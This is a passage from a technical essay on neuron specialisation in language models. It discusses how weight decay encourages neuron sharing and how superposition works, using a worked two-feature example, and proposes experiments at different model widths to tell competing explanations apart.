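This penalty can remove useless neurons, but it also encourages sharing. Suppose two tasks need to detect the same thing, and each has to write a vector of length 1 to the stream, in perpendicular directions. Two separate neurons incur a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. One neuron that writes the sum of the two vectors incurs $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8. That neuron writes both vectors whenever it is active, so sharing helps only if the unwanted vector does no harm. Addition in digits and addition in words probably share many such steps, while addition and grief share few. Some of the overlap within Han and colleagues' domains could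 thus come from a penalty on weights. Retraining a model without weight decay would show how much.

Han and colleagues' own explanation, interference between tasks that share neurons, is plausible but depends on physical limits. Interference matters because the model has a fixed number of neurons. With unlimited neurons, every computation could have its own.

### Limited width and superposition

A shortage of neurons can produce specialists, but it can also lead to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by having features share them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, studied this in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct artificial features.

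The simplest case has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and room for one number. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network can store

$$h = x_1 - x_2$$

and read the first feature as $h$ when it is positive and the second as $-h$ when it is negative. This works unless both features are 1. They then cancel, the network reads two zeros, and the squared error is 2. The average error is therefore $2p^2$. If the network instead stores only the first feature, its best guess for the second is always $p$, with an average error of $p(1-p)$. Sharing is better whenever

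$$2p^2 < p(1-p)$$

or $p < 1/3$. For features that are present 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.0099 to 0.0002, a factor of about 50.

Most properties of text are much rarer than that, so a model of limited width benefits greatly from having features share neurons. The resulting error depends on how often two features occur together, and features that never do can share neurons without error. This complicates the argument from interference. Deduction and grammar often have to work on the same token, so they should have separate neurons. Chemistry and wedding etiquette rarely appear together, so they could use the same ones. Interference during training might still separate them, because an adjustment for chemistry could make the model worse at wedding etiquette even if no text mentions both.

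The results of Han and colleagues partly fit this picture. Their language neurons were by far the most selective of the four groups, and language is needed on almost every token. The domains also shared far more neurons than expected by chance, as would be expected under superposition. But steps common to several domains would also produce this overlap. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the modes that Tigges and colleagues describe instead of whole neurons.

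Varying a model's width would also test the explanations against each other. Modules should be more distinct in narrower models if scarcity forces neurons to specialise, as the energy account supposes for brains, but less distinct if scarcity forces tasks to share neurons, in which case the overlap between domains should shrink as width increases. The six models that Han and colleagues compared differ in width, but also in depth, training data and family, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. Deciding between them would require training one transformer at several widths on the same text, with and without weight decay, and in one version with an explicit penalty on active neurons.
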